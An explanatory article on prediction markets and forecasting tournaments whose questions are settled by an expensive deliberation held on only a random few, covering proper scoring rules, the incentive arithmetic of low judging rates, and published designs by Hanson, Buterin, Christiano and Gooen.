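# Prediction markets on considered judgments, settled by judging a random few

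## What does it mean to bet on what a careful deliberation would conclude?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on how a question turns out. Most of the questions concern public events, such as elections, hurricanes and football matches. A smaller group of proposals uses these markets for questions that only careful thought can answer, such as whether a scientific paper is sound or whether a charity's project was worth its cost. Traders bet on the verdict of a deliberation, which is the conclusion of some slow and trusted process, such as one expert reading for a week, a panel, a jury or a commissioned study. Deliberation is expensive, so the organisers hold it on only a few questions, drawn at random, and pay out bets on those. For all the other questions, they use the market's price in place of a verdict.

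Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions that judges would settle in 1990, and others have since proposed their own designs. The clearest example comes from Ozzie Gooen, who writes about forecasting. To follow it, the reader first needs to know how bets turn into probabilities.

### Shares, prices and settlement

The basic instrument is a yes/no share. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, while a No share pays $1 if the answer is no. A Yes share price of $0.60 is usually read as about a 60% chance of the event, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. The exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, handled more than $25 billion of such trading in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*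 (2026).

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, explains where the shares come from. A bank takes $10 from a customer and hands over two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and one worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank runs no risk. A customer who doubts it will rain keeps the second coupon and sells the first. If rain coupons sell for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

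The standard argument for trusting that number, which the blog Astral Codex Ten sets out at length, is that traders can make money by correcting a wrong price. Suppose a trader has good reason to put the chance of yes at 90% and finds shares at 30 cents. On average she triples her money by buying. Her purchases push the price up, but at 45 cents she still expects to double her money, and she has no reason to stop until the price reaches 90 cents. Traders who think the price is too high push it down.

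The argument holds only if correcting a wrong price earns enough to be worth the trouble. Astral Codex Ten found a market on Futuur, a small exchange, that put the chance of humans reaching Mars by 2024 at 25%. Only about $100 was at stake. Nobody had corrected the price, which would have earned a trader about $33 after locking up the money for a year.

There is also the matter of what the price means when traders disagree. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start from traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each extra dollar matters less the richer they already are. At price m, a trader with wealth w who puts the chance of yes at b will want to hold

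w(b − m) / (m(1 − m))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Demand rises in a straight line with b. So if wealth has nothing to do with opinion, purchases and sales balance exactly when m equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different opinions from poorer ones, m is the wealth-weighted average. With other attitudes to risk the match is no longer exact, but for moderately spread beliefs Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the gap to be typically within a percentage point. The bad case is a crowd of traders who don't mind risk at all and stake everything they own. Then a price of $0.33 marks the 67th percentile of opinion, which may be some way from the average. "The price is a probability" is therefore shorthand for something looser: the price is roughly the average opinion of the people who cared to trade, with more weight on those who had more money.

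A market settles when someone declares the answer and the operator pays the winning shares. This is easy for a question like whether it rained on Monday, and ordinary exchanges prefer such questions. Under the CFTC's proposed rule, the lack of clear and objective criteria for settling a contract would count against allowing it. Nearly all the expense of a market on considered judgments comes from settling it. In Hanson's design, a judging organisation agrees in advance to deliver a verdict for a fee, which comes out of the value of the shares. The judges could also give partial verdicts. If they came down 98% in favour of a claim, its shares would pay 98% of their face value. The simpler convention is a verdict v that is either 1, for yes, or 0, for no.

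### Tournaments and the quadratic rule

In a forecasting tournament, forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading. The organisers combine these into one figure and score each forecaster once the answer is known. Neither tournaments nor prediction markets are clearly more accurate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compared them in an experiment with more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the tournament forecasts, but better ways of combining those forecasts made the tournament more accurate than the market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) later compared tournament teams with markets that used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two, and selecting skilled forecasters mattered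 much more than the choice of format.

A tournament needs a formula for turning forecasts into pay. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus considers the obvious one, which is to pay people the probability they gave to whatever happened. This is a bad formula because it rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, while a forecaster who says 5%, knowing it to be wrong, averages 0.80.

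A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the highest expected pay. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play and arrived at the quadratic rule. In the form that Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, use, with r for the stated probability, it reads

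pay = 1 − (v − r)²

Take a forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of a yes verdict, and suppose the units are dollars.

| Stated probability r | Pay if yes | Pay if no | Expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Forecasters always maximize their expected pay by reporting their real probability. If that probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected pay is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. The middle term is the expected loss from uncertainty. At p = 0.6 it is 0.24, the same expected penalty that *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives for this case. The table also shows that small departures from the honest report make little difference, since reporting 0.5 instead of 0.6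 lowers the expected pay by only one cent.

The rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want a high average score. Organisers who give a single prize to the top scorer remove that incentive. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5, for which Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win unless she lies, even though she is the best forecaster of the three. The winner of a 2017 basketball-prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing his predictions.

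### A hundred papers and ten reviews

So far we have assumed that the answer eventually turns up. When a question calls for judgment, somebody has to produce the answer, and that is expensive. Ordinary peer review is one of the cheaper ways to do it. Reviewers who answered the survey in *Scientific sinkhole* spent about four hours on a first review, worth $179 at their wages. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. A systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the studies on one medical question, takes 67.3 weeks on average and costs more than $141,000 in labour, according to earlier estimates cited in *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine*. Perhaps as a result, up-to-date reviews covered only 10% to 17% of the primary evidence in one analysis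 of the lung cancer literature. There are far more questions than anyone will pay to have answered to that standard.

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, imagines a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. Her procedure is long and thorough, and many people trust it, but she is only one person. So a group of predictors gets a month to forecast her scores on 100 papers. The organisers then pick 10 of the papers at random, and Samantha reviews those.

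Gooen has predictors give a probability for each of the ten possible scores. We can simplify this to a yes/no question by asking whether Samantha would give a paper 7 or more. Suppose a predictor says 0.8. If the organisers draw the paper and Samantha gives it an 8, then v = 1 and the quadratic rule pays 0.96. If she gives it a 5, then v = 0 and the rule pays 0.36. If the paper isn't drawn, the predictor gets nothing, and the group's combined forecast becomes the published answer. (In a market, returning all stakes on unjudged papers would have the same effect.) The judging rate q, the probability that any given question is judged, is one in ten here. Because the draw is random, it reduces the expected pay for every forecast by the same factor, so the honest forecast is still the best one.

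Gooen supposes that a reviewer might typically spend 4 hours on a paper, so reviewing all 100 would take 400 hours. If the same 400 hours went to only 10 papers, each would get 40 hours, enough to check the data and rerun an analysis. Predictors would then forecast the 40-hour verdict for every one of the 100 papers. A reader who looks up one of the 90 unreviewed papers would get a forecast of a deep review instead of an actual shallow one.

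Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the predictors guess and how much time they spend. Five people spending twenty minutes on each of 100 papers use about 167 hours. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* discusses how much an organiser should spend on predictors and how much on the evaluation they are predicting. Gooen, who wrote it, suspects that there are ways to spend less on the evaluators. He also doubted that formal markets could run at the scale he had in mind and preferred tournament-style tools, where people just state their probabilities.

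The ten reviews also serve as an audit of the forecasts. Since nobody knew in advance which papers would be chosen, the ten are a fair sample of the hundred, and Samantha's verdicts on them show how far to trust the forecasts on the rest. One batch is weak evidence, though. If the predictors gave every paper a 0.7 chance of a yes and that was exactly right, we would expect seven yeses out of ten, but five or nine would be unremarkable. After a year of monthly batches there would be 120 verdicts, and 95% of the time the share of yeses should be within about eight percentage points of 70%. Gooen therefore expects trust in the predictors to build over many rounds.

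### A forecast of the verdict is not a forecast of the truth

A price of 0.8 estimates the probability that this particular deliberation, if held on this question, would end in a yes, which is different from the probability that the paper is good. Gooen likewise has predictors forecast the output of a named process, so a question about national income would really be about national income according to whoever measures it.

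The two probabilities can lie well apart. Let c be the chance that a claim is true, a the chance of a yes verdict if it is true, and b the chance of a yes verdict if it is false. Then

chance of a yes verdict = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Suppose traders give a claim a 30% chance of being true, and suppose the panel says yes to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The right price is 27 + 14 = 41 cents. Even a trader who knew the claim was false should not sell below 20 cents, because the panel might wrongly say yes. A reader who knew both error rates could work back from 41 cents to the 30% chance. Usually nobody knows them, and more or better traders don't help, because they are predicting the panel's answer, including its mistakes.

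Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries thought it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener opening a market on it, to be judged by an official body of geologists a century later. If a second market on the same claim had been settled by a panel of leading geologists in 1930, a trader who was sure that Wegener was right should have bought in the first market and sold in the second. The two prices would have differed without either being mistaken, because they would have been forecasts of different deliberations, only one of which was likely to get the answer right.

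Ordinary markets have this gap too. A share in an election pays out according to the result the operator declares, and a trader who sees a 15% chance that the operator will cheat or settle the question wrongly won't trade on a 10% mispricing. The gap is usually too small to matter for elections and rainfall, but it can take up most of traders' attention when the question is settled by judgment.

Hanson argues for accepting a panel's verdict on the grounds that people who argue already believe that enough study by a knowledgeable and detached group would reveal the right answer. If the group is also diverse and independent, they expect they would come to agree with it, so they should let it settle their bet. He admits that this is partly faith. Opinions may converge less often than people like to think, and he wanted historians to test this on randomly chosen scientific controversies from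 past centuries. He also expected questions about the morality of abortion or the nature of God to fare worse than scientific ones. A market could still price those questions, since a panel can vote on anything, but the price would reflect how that panel was likely to vote. Readers would have no reason to defer to it unless they had reason to defer to the panel.

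## Who has proposed such markets, and how do their designs differ?

Most of the published designs come from Hanson, Gooen, Vitalik Buterin and Paul Christiano. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024), Buterin credits Hanson with the idea of opening a market on what a trusted but expensive process would decide, and then hardly ever running the process.

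Hanson's 1990 paper does propose choosing questions for judgment by lot, but for a different reason and with harsher consequences for the traders.

### Hanson's audit lottery

In Hanson's design, traders pay the judges out of their stakes, up to a cap that everyone accepts before trading opens. A small market may not raise enough. In Hanson's example, John and Mary each bet $5 on whether it will rain on Monday. With a 10% cap, they can pay a judge at most $1, but the meteorologist they want charges $5.

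His solution is an "audit lottery", for which he cites a textbook on law and economics. The bank gambles the whole $10 with whichever approved outsider offers the best price. If it wins, the $10 becomes $50, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the new total pays the meteorologist. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs to judge anything.

At fair odds the bank wins one time in five. In general, if the traders have put in C dollars, the cap is f and the judges charge J, the gamble has to turn C into J/f. The chance of winning it, and so the judging rate, is

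q = f·C / J

whenever that comes to less than 1. The judging rate therefore rises with the money at stake. On average the traders do no worse than in a market that can afford its judge. If it rains, John's coupon pays $45 one time in five, which averages $9, and $9 is also what he would have collected if the fee had come straight out of his $10.

The same arithmetic lets traders in tiny markets buy very thorough verdicts. Traders who had staked $1,410 under a 10% cap could pay for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $141,000 systematic review. But a winning $10 coupon would then pay $9,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing, and few people want to own such a coupon. Hanson saw this as the main limit on the method. Most people value a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars. If the stakes have to be tiny to avoid this problem,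 betting isn't worth the bother. Traders could insure themselves, though, by betting on the other side of the same lottery.

Ideally, in his view, the judges would hardly ever sit. Their fee comes out of every coupon, so traders have a reason to sell before the judging date, which he compares to settling out of court. He also describes an "argue lottery", which has no judges and simply concentrates the money on fewer questions in the hope that people will discuss those properly. When judges do reach a verdict, he wants them to have something to lose. Up to a fixed fraction of their fee would buy them shares in an appeals market, which an independent group would settle later or at greater expense. The shares would pay if the appeal upheld the verdict.

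Random judging dates from 1990 at the latest, so Buterin's credit is right to that extent. But Hanson used the lottery because some markets would have too little money to pay their judges. He didn't describe an institution that uses markets to answer a stream of routine questions and checks a few of them. His design also has no refund rule, so traders whose question isn't drawn lose everything.

### Moderating a forum

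A quarter of a century later, *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (Buterin, 2015) described something much closer to the hundred papers and ten reviews. Buterin, who thanks Vlad Zamfir, another Ethereum researcher, for many of the ideas, was thinking about discussion sites such as Reddit. Reddit's users vote bad comments down, but this takes an hour or two, and the comments stay on the front page in the meantime. If a burst of downvotes could remove a comment at once, a vocal minority could censor whatever it disliked. Sites can appoint moderators with the power to act alone, but many users object to such central authority.

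On Buterin's imaginary PredictionReddit, each comment has its own market. An upvote is a bet that a panel would accept the comment as good, and a downvote is a bet that it wouldn't. The commenter has to place the first bet, in favour of the comment. Votes then move the price, and the site shows comments with high prices more prominently. Only 1% of comments go to a "meta-moderation panel", which votes each one good or bad, or gives it a score in between, and the bets on those comments pay out according to its vote.

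The compulsory first bet comes from a scheme against junk email in the same essay. A sender locks up, say, a dollar, which the recipient can destroy if the message is spam. Buterin considers this deposit essentially equivalent to a prediction market: it is a compulsory bet, which a market lets other people challenge or back. The deposit deters spam less on the forum, because the panel looks at only one comment in a hundred, whereas every recipient of a junk email can destroy the sender's dollar. If the site returns the stakes on all the other comments (Buterin doesn't specify), a spammer who stakes 50 cents per comment and loses it whenever the panel looks at one would pay half a cent per comment on average.

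Buterin left several parts of the design open. The panel could include everyone in the community, if the site could stop people from voting through many accounts. The site could also judge every comment but show each one to only a few panel members, as long as there were enough of them to make it impractical to collude and bet on their own verdict. Or the chance of judging could rise with trading volume, as it does in Hanson's lottery, so that the comments with the most attention would also have the highest stakes. He thought markets might gain acceptance more easily through small decisions like these, worth tens of dollars or even ten cents, than through bank bailouts and trade agreements.

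Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, describes a design that uses rare verdicts but no bets. In his "virtual moderation", a trusted moderator rules on a limited number of comments, and the site uses machine learning to predict from readers' votes how she would rule on the rest. Christiano relied on votes because he didn't think the software of the time could judge a comment from its text, as today's language models can.

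Suppose the moderator hides about a tenth of all comments, but has hidden four fifths of those that Alice voted down and a tenth of those that Bob voted down. The model will learn that a downvote from Alice is strong evidence that the moderator would hide a comment, and that one from Bob is no evidence either way. Under virtual moderation, voters can therefore vote for what they believe without guessing what the moderator thinks, and even someone who reliably disagrees with the moderator improves the model's predictions. On PredictionReddit, a voter who disagrees with the panel loses money unless she votes for what the panel will say.

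The drawback is that nobody earns anything by voting carefully, and attackers can try to teach the model false patterns. The model also has little to go on if readers don't vote. Christiano saw no theoretical minimum for the number of rulings. Even if a moderator charged a very large sum per ruling, a site might manage by asking her very rarely. In the long run he hoped to give each reader a personalised view of the discussion. He was also open to other kinds of predictor, including contractors paid according to the quality of their predictions. Someone who had read both proposals soon suggested combining them, with a model setting the opening odds and people betting against it where they saw a mistake. The forum could then spend less on subsidies, because people would only need to correct the model's errors.

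Buterin returned to the subject in 2018, when scammers had overrun cryptocurrency discussions on Twitter. This time he began with a single moderator, Doug, who is slow, sometimes asleep, and can inspect fewer than 0.01% of posts. People bet for or against a post at even odds. If they put 40 units on "up" and 30 on "down", only 30 of the upvoters' units can be matched, so each upvoter risks 0.75 for every unit offered. The site picks a few posts for Doug, either at random or in proportion to the money bet, and he rules on them a day or two later. Bettors on every other post get their money back. Readers' software flags or hides any post with more money against it than for it.

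Even odds keep this simple, but they make the betting totals a poor guide to how likely Doug is to approve. Anyone who puts the chance of approval above one half should bet "up", whether she thinks it is 55% or 95%. Even odds also give people no reason to bet early, and a quick answer was a main aim. To fix this, Buterin proposed starting with slightly unfavourable odds, such as risking 1.2 to win 1, and using the margin to fund an automated market maker. Prices would then move as people bet, and early bettors would get better prices.

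Buterin also became more cautious about what such a market should decide. In 2015 the panel had ruled on whether a comment was good, but in 2018 he wanted to use the bets only for posts that are unmistakably spam, fraud or otherwise malicious. For anything more subjective, he thought it important to ask the community what it thinks, not what it expects a moderator to think. Because Doug could bet on his own rulings, Buterin preferred to replace him with a DAO, an organisation that makes decisions by vote on a blockchain, where secretly agreeing to cheat the bettors would be harder.

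### Judging research, now and in thirty years

Gooen published his scheme in November 2018. Anything that produces verdicts can take Samantha's place in it. He imagines a scientist who lists 100 yes/no questions and promises to answer a random few of them in ten years. He also imagines lower courts whose job is to predict exactly what a higher court would rule, with the higher court rehearing some of the cases. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* has a harder example, in which forecasters predict what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to national income.

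Promises like these may not be kept if the judge loses interest or dies. Gooen expected individuals to fail fairly often after a few years, so he preferred organisations as judges, perhaps with legal trusts to ensure the evaluations took place. He also expected the predictors to become useful to the judge. Some would learn which arguments and data Samantha cares about and write them up for her, which could save her time and improve her reviews. It could also bias her, so that her reviews would no longer be an independent check on the people who had supplied the arguments. He thought machine-learning systems might take over part of the predicting once there were enough human predictions to learn from.

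The next day, by coincidence, Hanson proposed a similar plan for science. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that students, journalists and funders pay to associate with prestigious scientists, and that this is unlikely to change. He would keep the prestige but measure it better. Each scientific paper would have a small chance of being selected about 30 years later. Historians who specialise in evaluating science would study the selected papers and rank each against others of its time, based on how important the topic was, how true and new the claims were, how much influence the paper had, and how much it could have had if more people had noticed it. Several groups could work independently, and the median of their rankings would be used.

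People would meanwhile trade on what the rank would be if the historians chose the paper. With Hanson's coupons from 1990, a trader could do this without losing her stake if the paper isn't chosen. She splits $10 into an "evaluated" coupon, which she uses for her bets, and a "not evaluated" coupon, which she keeps and which returns her $10 if the paper isn't chosen. This has the same effect as a refund rule, so the 2018 plan is closer than the 1990 plan to the idea Buterin credits to Hanson.

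A payoff 30 years away need not deter traders, because they can sell at any time, and people already trade 30-year bonds. Hanson worries more about the historians. He wants each generation's work to have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being re-examined by another generation of historians 30 years later, without end. Markets would also predict how well a historian's rankings would hold up, and the prices would help decide who gets the job. Journals could publish the submissions with the highest predicted rank, and universities could hire people the same way. As a first step, he suggests paying historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago. If separate teams disagreed badly about the same papers, a market would have little to predict.

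In a later post, *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson moves the historians to "a century or two" from now and changes their question to which projects did most to add to what we know, or to preserve and teach it. He expects the market prices to agree largely with present reputations and is interested in the exceptions. If professors think a price is too low for someone they admire, they can buy, and he would ask those who don't why they are leaving the profit to others. That challenge is weaker than it sounds, because an academic might be right about a colleague and still not want to tie up money in a bet on the opinions of historians who aren't yet born.

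### Info finance and distilled human judgement

By 2024 Buterin was calling the whole family of ideas "info finance". According to the passages in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), organisers start with a fact that somebody wants to know, then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information". One example is a market on the verdicts of an expensive human process. In Buterin's illustration, the organisers run the process 0.01% of the time, on questions they pick at random, by trading volume, or by a mixture of the two. They also spend a little money on each question to subsidise a market maker.

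He offers three ways to deal with the other 99.99% of the markets. The organisers can reverse all the trades, pay everyone nothing, or round the average price to 0 or 1 and settle the market as if that were the verdict. A trader might buy a Yes share for 60 cents in a market whose average price turns out to be 70 cents. If the organisers reverse the trades, she gets her 60 cents back. If they pay nothing, she loses it. If they settle by the average price, she collects a dollar, although no one has deliberated on the question and she has only predicted what other traders would think.

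Buterin thought the time was right for such markets because AI programs could trade where the profits are too small to interest skilled people. With AI trading, he expected even a market with $10 of volume to produce fairly good information. He wanted to use these markets in DAOs, whose members are asked to vote more often than they want to. Human and AI traders would predict how a vote would go, and the members would seldom have to hold one.

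The same essay uses the phrase "distilled human judgment". Machine-learning researchers distil a large model by training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it. Here, a group of people takes the place of the large, expensive model. In 2025 Buterin set out a fuller procedure that no longer needs a market.

The design starts with a list of perhaps a million questions, such as which comments break a site's rules or how much credit each contributor deserves for a project. A jury answers perhaps 100, taking as much care as it likes. The jury's questions can be indirect, since jurors may find it easier to say whether Alice deserves more credit than Bob, and how many times more, than to give Alice's percentage. Anyone may then submit answers to the entire list, using AI or any other method. The organisers compare these submissions with the jury's answers and use the combination of submissions that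 fits best to answer the remaining questions.

The organisers might want a combination of entries rather than just the best one. Suppose, for example, that the jury has answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organisers measure fit by adding up the squared gaps from the jury's answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
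| Jury | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | |
| Entry A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.030 |
| Entry B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.210 |
| Three parts A, one part B | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.775 | 0.004 |

Entry B is much worse than Entry A, but it errs in the opposite direction each time, so mixing a little of B into A cancels most of A's error. This could easily be luck with three answers, but that is much less likely with 100 answers and only a few entries to combine.

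Buterin's 2024 essay had already suggested using this to allocate donations in Ethereum. Donors want to pay for software that everyone relies on, but the money tends to go to people who are good at campaigning for it. Buterin proposed tracing which projects each success depended on and using distilled judgement to estimate how much each had contributed. A contest called Deep Funding later tried this. Buterin has also applied info finance to AI governance, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. Developers would contribute models to an open market, anyone could trigger a spot check on a model, and a human jury would evaluate it.

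### The designs compared

| Design | Who deliberates | Judging rate | How questions are picked | What happens to the rest | Who predicts | Use of the predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's audit lottery, 1990 | Judges hired for the question | Rises with the money bet | By a gamble, if the bets can't cover the fee | Traders lose their stakes | Any trader | Public consensus on scientific claims |
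| Buterin's PredictionReddit, 2015 | A panel, perhaps the whole community | 1% | At random, or by trading volume | The price still ranks the comment; refunds not specified | Users, through votes that are bets | Order of comments |
| Christiano's virtual moderation, 2016 | A trusted moderator | Low, with no fixed figure | Left open | The model's prediction stands | Machine learning, from users' votes | Moderating comments |
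| Buterin's content curation, 2018 | One moderator, preferably a DAO | Under 0.01% | At random, or by money bet | Bettors get refunds | Users, through bets | Flagging spam and scams |
| Gooen's general scheme, 2018 | Any trusted person or organisation | 10% in the example | At random in the example | The forecast stands | Forecasters, later perhaps software | Ratings of papers, projects and much else |
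| Hanson's prestige markets, 2018 | Historians, about 30 years later | Small, with no fixed figure | At random | Conditional bets lapse | Any trader | Publishing, hiring and grants |
| Buterin's info finance, 2024 | Any trusted but costly process | 0.01% | At random, by trading volume, or both | Refund, nothing, or settlement by average price | Human and AI traders | Moderation and DAO decisions |
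| Buterin's distilled human judgement, 2025 | A jury | 0.01% (100 in a million) | The jury answers a small sample | The best-fitting combination stands | Anyone with a full list, usually with AI | Dividing credit and funding, moderation |

The share of questions judged ranges from 10% down to 0.01% or less. A low rate alone is no reason to distrust the predictions, because 100 randomly chosen verdicts measure their accuracy about as well when drawn from a million questions as from a thousand. But if an organiser adds questions without judging more of them, each prediction is less likely to earn its author anything. The organiser can raise the stakes to compensate.

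The designs also reward different kinds of knowledge. A trader who knows that one paper rests on faked data can bet on that paper and ignore the rest. Under distilled human judgement, she would have to submit answers to all million questions, and this knowledge would improve her score only if the jury happened to answer the question about that paper. The procedure mainly rewards people with a method that works tolerably well across the whole list. That suits routine questions about credit or spam, where nobody knows much about any single one, but it suits scientific papers less well, because the person who knows what is wrong with one paper may know nothing about the others.

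## Do prices stay honest when only a few questions are ever judged?

When a jury answers 100 questions out of a million, someone who predicts its answer to any one of the million will almost certainly never learn whether she was right. She still does best by stating the probability she believes, provided that the organisers draw the questions blindly and treat the unjudged ones in the right way. The low judging rate only reduces how much she can expect to lose by stating a different one.

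### Why the true probability is still the best report

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a yes verdict at p and reports r. If the draw picks her question, she gets 1 − (v − r)² under the quadratic rule. If it doesn't, she gets a fixed amount k, which may be zero. Her expected pay is

q × [1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²] + (1 − q) × k

As before, her report appears only in the term (p − r)², and multiplying that term by q shrinks it without changing where it is zero. So her best report is p, whether q is 1, 0.1 or 0.0001. The term disappears only at q = 0, where every report pays the same. The same reasoning applies to any proper scoring rule, because multiplying every expected score by the same positive q doesn't change which report scores highest.

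The argument needs a blind draw because p is the chance of a yes verdict on a question that the organisers actually judge, and only a blind draw makes this the same as the chance for questions in general. Suppose that a journal's judges never make mistakes, but look only at papers that readers have complained about. Say 30% of papers are flawed, and readers complain about half of the flawed ones and a tenth of the sound ones. The judges then see 22% of all papers, made up of 15% that are flawed and 7% that are sound. A forecaster who can't see the complaints maximises her pay by giving every paper a 68% chance (15/22) of being flawed, although she knows that only 30% of all papers are. The draw also must not depend on the forecasts, since otherwise a forecaster might gain by steering the judges towards the questions on which she expects to do best.

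The same reasoning works for a market with a refund rule. A trader who buys a Yes share at price m gains v − m if the question comes up, and otherwise gets her money back. On average she makes

q(p − m)

With p = 0.7, m = 0.6 and q = 0.1, she makes one cent on average by buying, compared with ten cents if the organisers judged every question. At a price of 0.8, she would lose a cent on average by buying and gain a cent by selling. She therefore buys when the price is below her own probability and sells when it is above, as she would in an ordinary market.

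The judging rate doesn't matter to cautious traders either, such as the traders with logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed. If a question isn't judged, a refund puts such a trader back where she started, however much she bought. She can therefore ignore that case when deciding how much to buy, and she will want as many shares as she would in an ordinary market. In theory, the price is the same at a judging rate of 0.01% as at 100%. This assumes that she decides on each market separately and that tying up her money costs her nothing, neither of which is quite true when thousands of markets are open at once.

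The quadratic rule leads cautious forecasters to report probabilities too close to 0.5. Someone who values a payment at its square root, and who believes p = 0.6, does best by reporting about 0.575, because this narrows the gap between her two possible payments. She would report the same figure at any judging rate above zero, so the random draw does not cause the problem. Organisers can fix it by paying in lottery tickets, which turns a score of 0.84 into an 84% chance of winning a fixed prize. A forecaster who wants the best chance of the prize will then report 0.6, however much she dislikes risk.

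### What it costs to misreport, and the 1/q correction

Reporting r when one believes p costs q(p − r)² on average. The forecaster who believes 60% and says 50% loses one cent if the organisers judge everything, a tenth of a cent if they judge one question in ten, and a ten-thousandth of a cent if they judge one in ten thousand. Even if she says 100%, she loses only 0.0016 cents at the lowest of these rates. Almost any other motive is stronger than that. She may want a friend's paper to look good, or she may be in a hurry. (Whether she will do any research for such sums is a further problem.)

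The obvious remedy is to divide the pay by q. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this works in a more general setting. In a decision market, a sponsor asks for forecasts of what would happen under each of several actions, then takes one of them. Nobody learns what the other actions would have led to, so forecasts about them can't be scored, just like forecasts on unjudged questions. In their scheme, the sponsor chooses the action by a lottery in which every action has some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the lottery picks an action that had a 5% chance, a forecast about it earns twenty times the normal score. The probability cancels, and the forecaster's expected pay is the same as if the sponsor could try every action and score every forecast.

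They also proved that the scheme fails if an action has no chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about that action, their disagreement can't affect anyone's pay, so no formula can give both of them a strict incentive to be truthful. In the market on considered judgments, this corresponds to q = 0.

Random selection is easier to carry out in these markets than in decision markets. A decision market's sponsor must give every action some chance of being chosen, and so will occasionally have to hire the worse candidate or launch the worse product. An organiser who draws questions at random only has to pay for a deliberation, which costs about the same whichever question is drawn. When q is the same for every question and nobody can influence it, forecasters have an incentive to be honest even without the correction, which only strengthens that incentive.

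But the correction makes pay very erratic. Take again the forecaster who believes 60% and says so, with pay in dollars.

| Judging rate q | Pay if judged yes | Pay if judged no | Expected pay | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 8.40 | 6.40 | 0.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.0001 | 8,400 | 6,400 | 0.76 | 77 |

At the lowest rate she gets nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes this and large worst-case losses for the sponsor as general drawbacks of small selection probabilities.

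Market makers usually pay only for improvements on the previous forecast, so the forecaster can now lose money. Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and she changes it to 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, she gains 9 cents if the verdict is yes and loses 11 cents if it is no. She believes yes has a 60% chance, so she expects to make one cent. After the correction at q = 0.0001, she has a small chance of winning $900 and a slightly smaller chance of losing $1,100. Her expected gain is still one cent. To make sure she can pay, the organisers would have to ask for a $1,100 deposit, which few people would put up for an expected gain of one cent.

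Someone who forecasts every question faces much less risk. Suppose she answers a million questions, each with a 60% chance of yes, and the jury judges 100 of them. If the organisers multiply each score by 10,000, she can expect about $760,000, give or take some $10,000, because the luck averages out over 100 verdicts. A specialist who knows about a single paper bears far more risk, since she has only one chance in ten thousand of being paid for it. The organisers still spend as much on forecasters as they would by paying 76 cents for each of a million scored forecasts, so they save only on deliberation.

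### Three ways to treat the unjudged questions

In 2024 Vitalik Buterin expected the market to come to mirror the expensive judging process, because only people who helped it do so would make money. Whether those people make money depends heavily on which of his three rules for unjudged questions the organisers choose.

| Rule for unjudged questions | Value of a Yes share | Value of a No share |
| --- | --- | --- |
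| Refund | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Nothing, with $1 for a winning share | $0.07 | $0.03 |
| Nothing, with $10 for a winning share | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Settlement by average price, if traders expect it to be high | $0.97 | $0.03 |
| Settlement by average price, if traders expect it to be low | $0.07 | $0.93 |

The values are for q = 0.1 and p = 0.7. For the refund rule, "value" means the price at which a trader's expected profit is zero.

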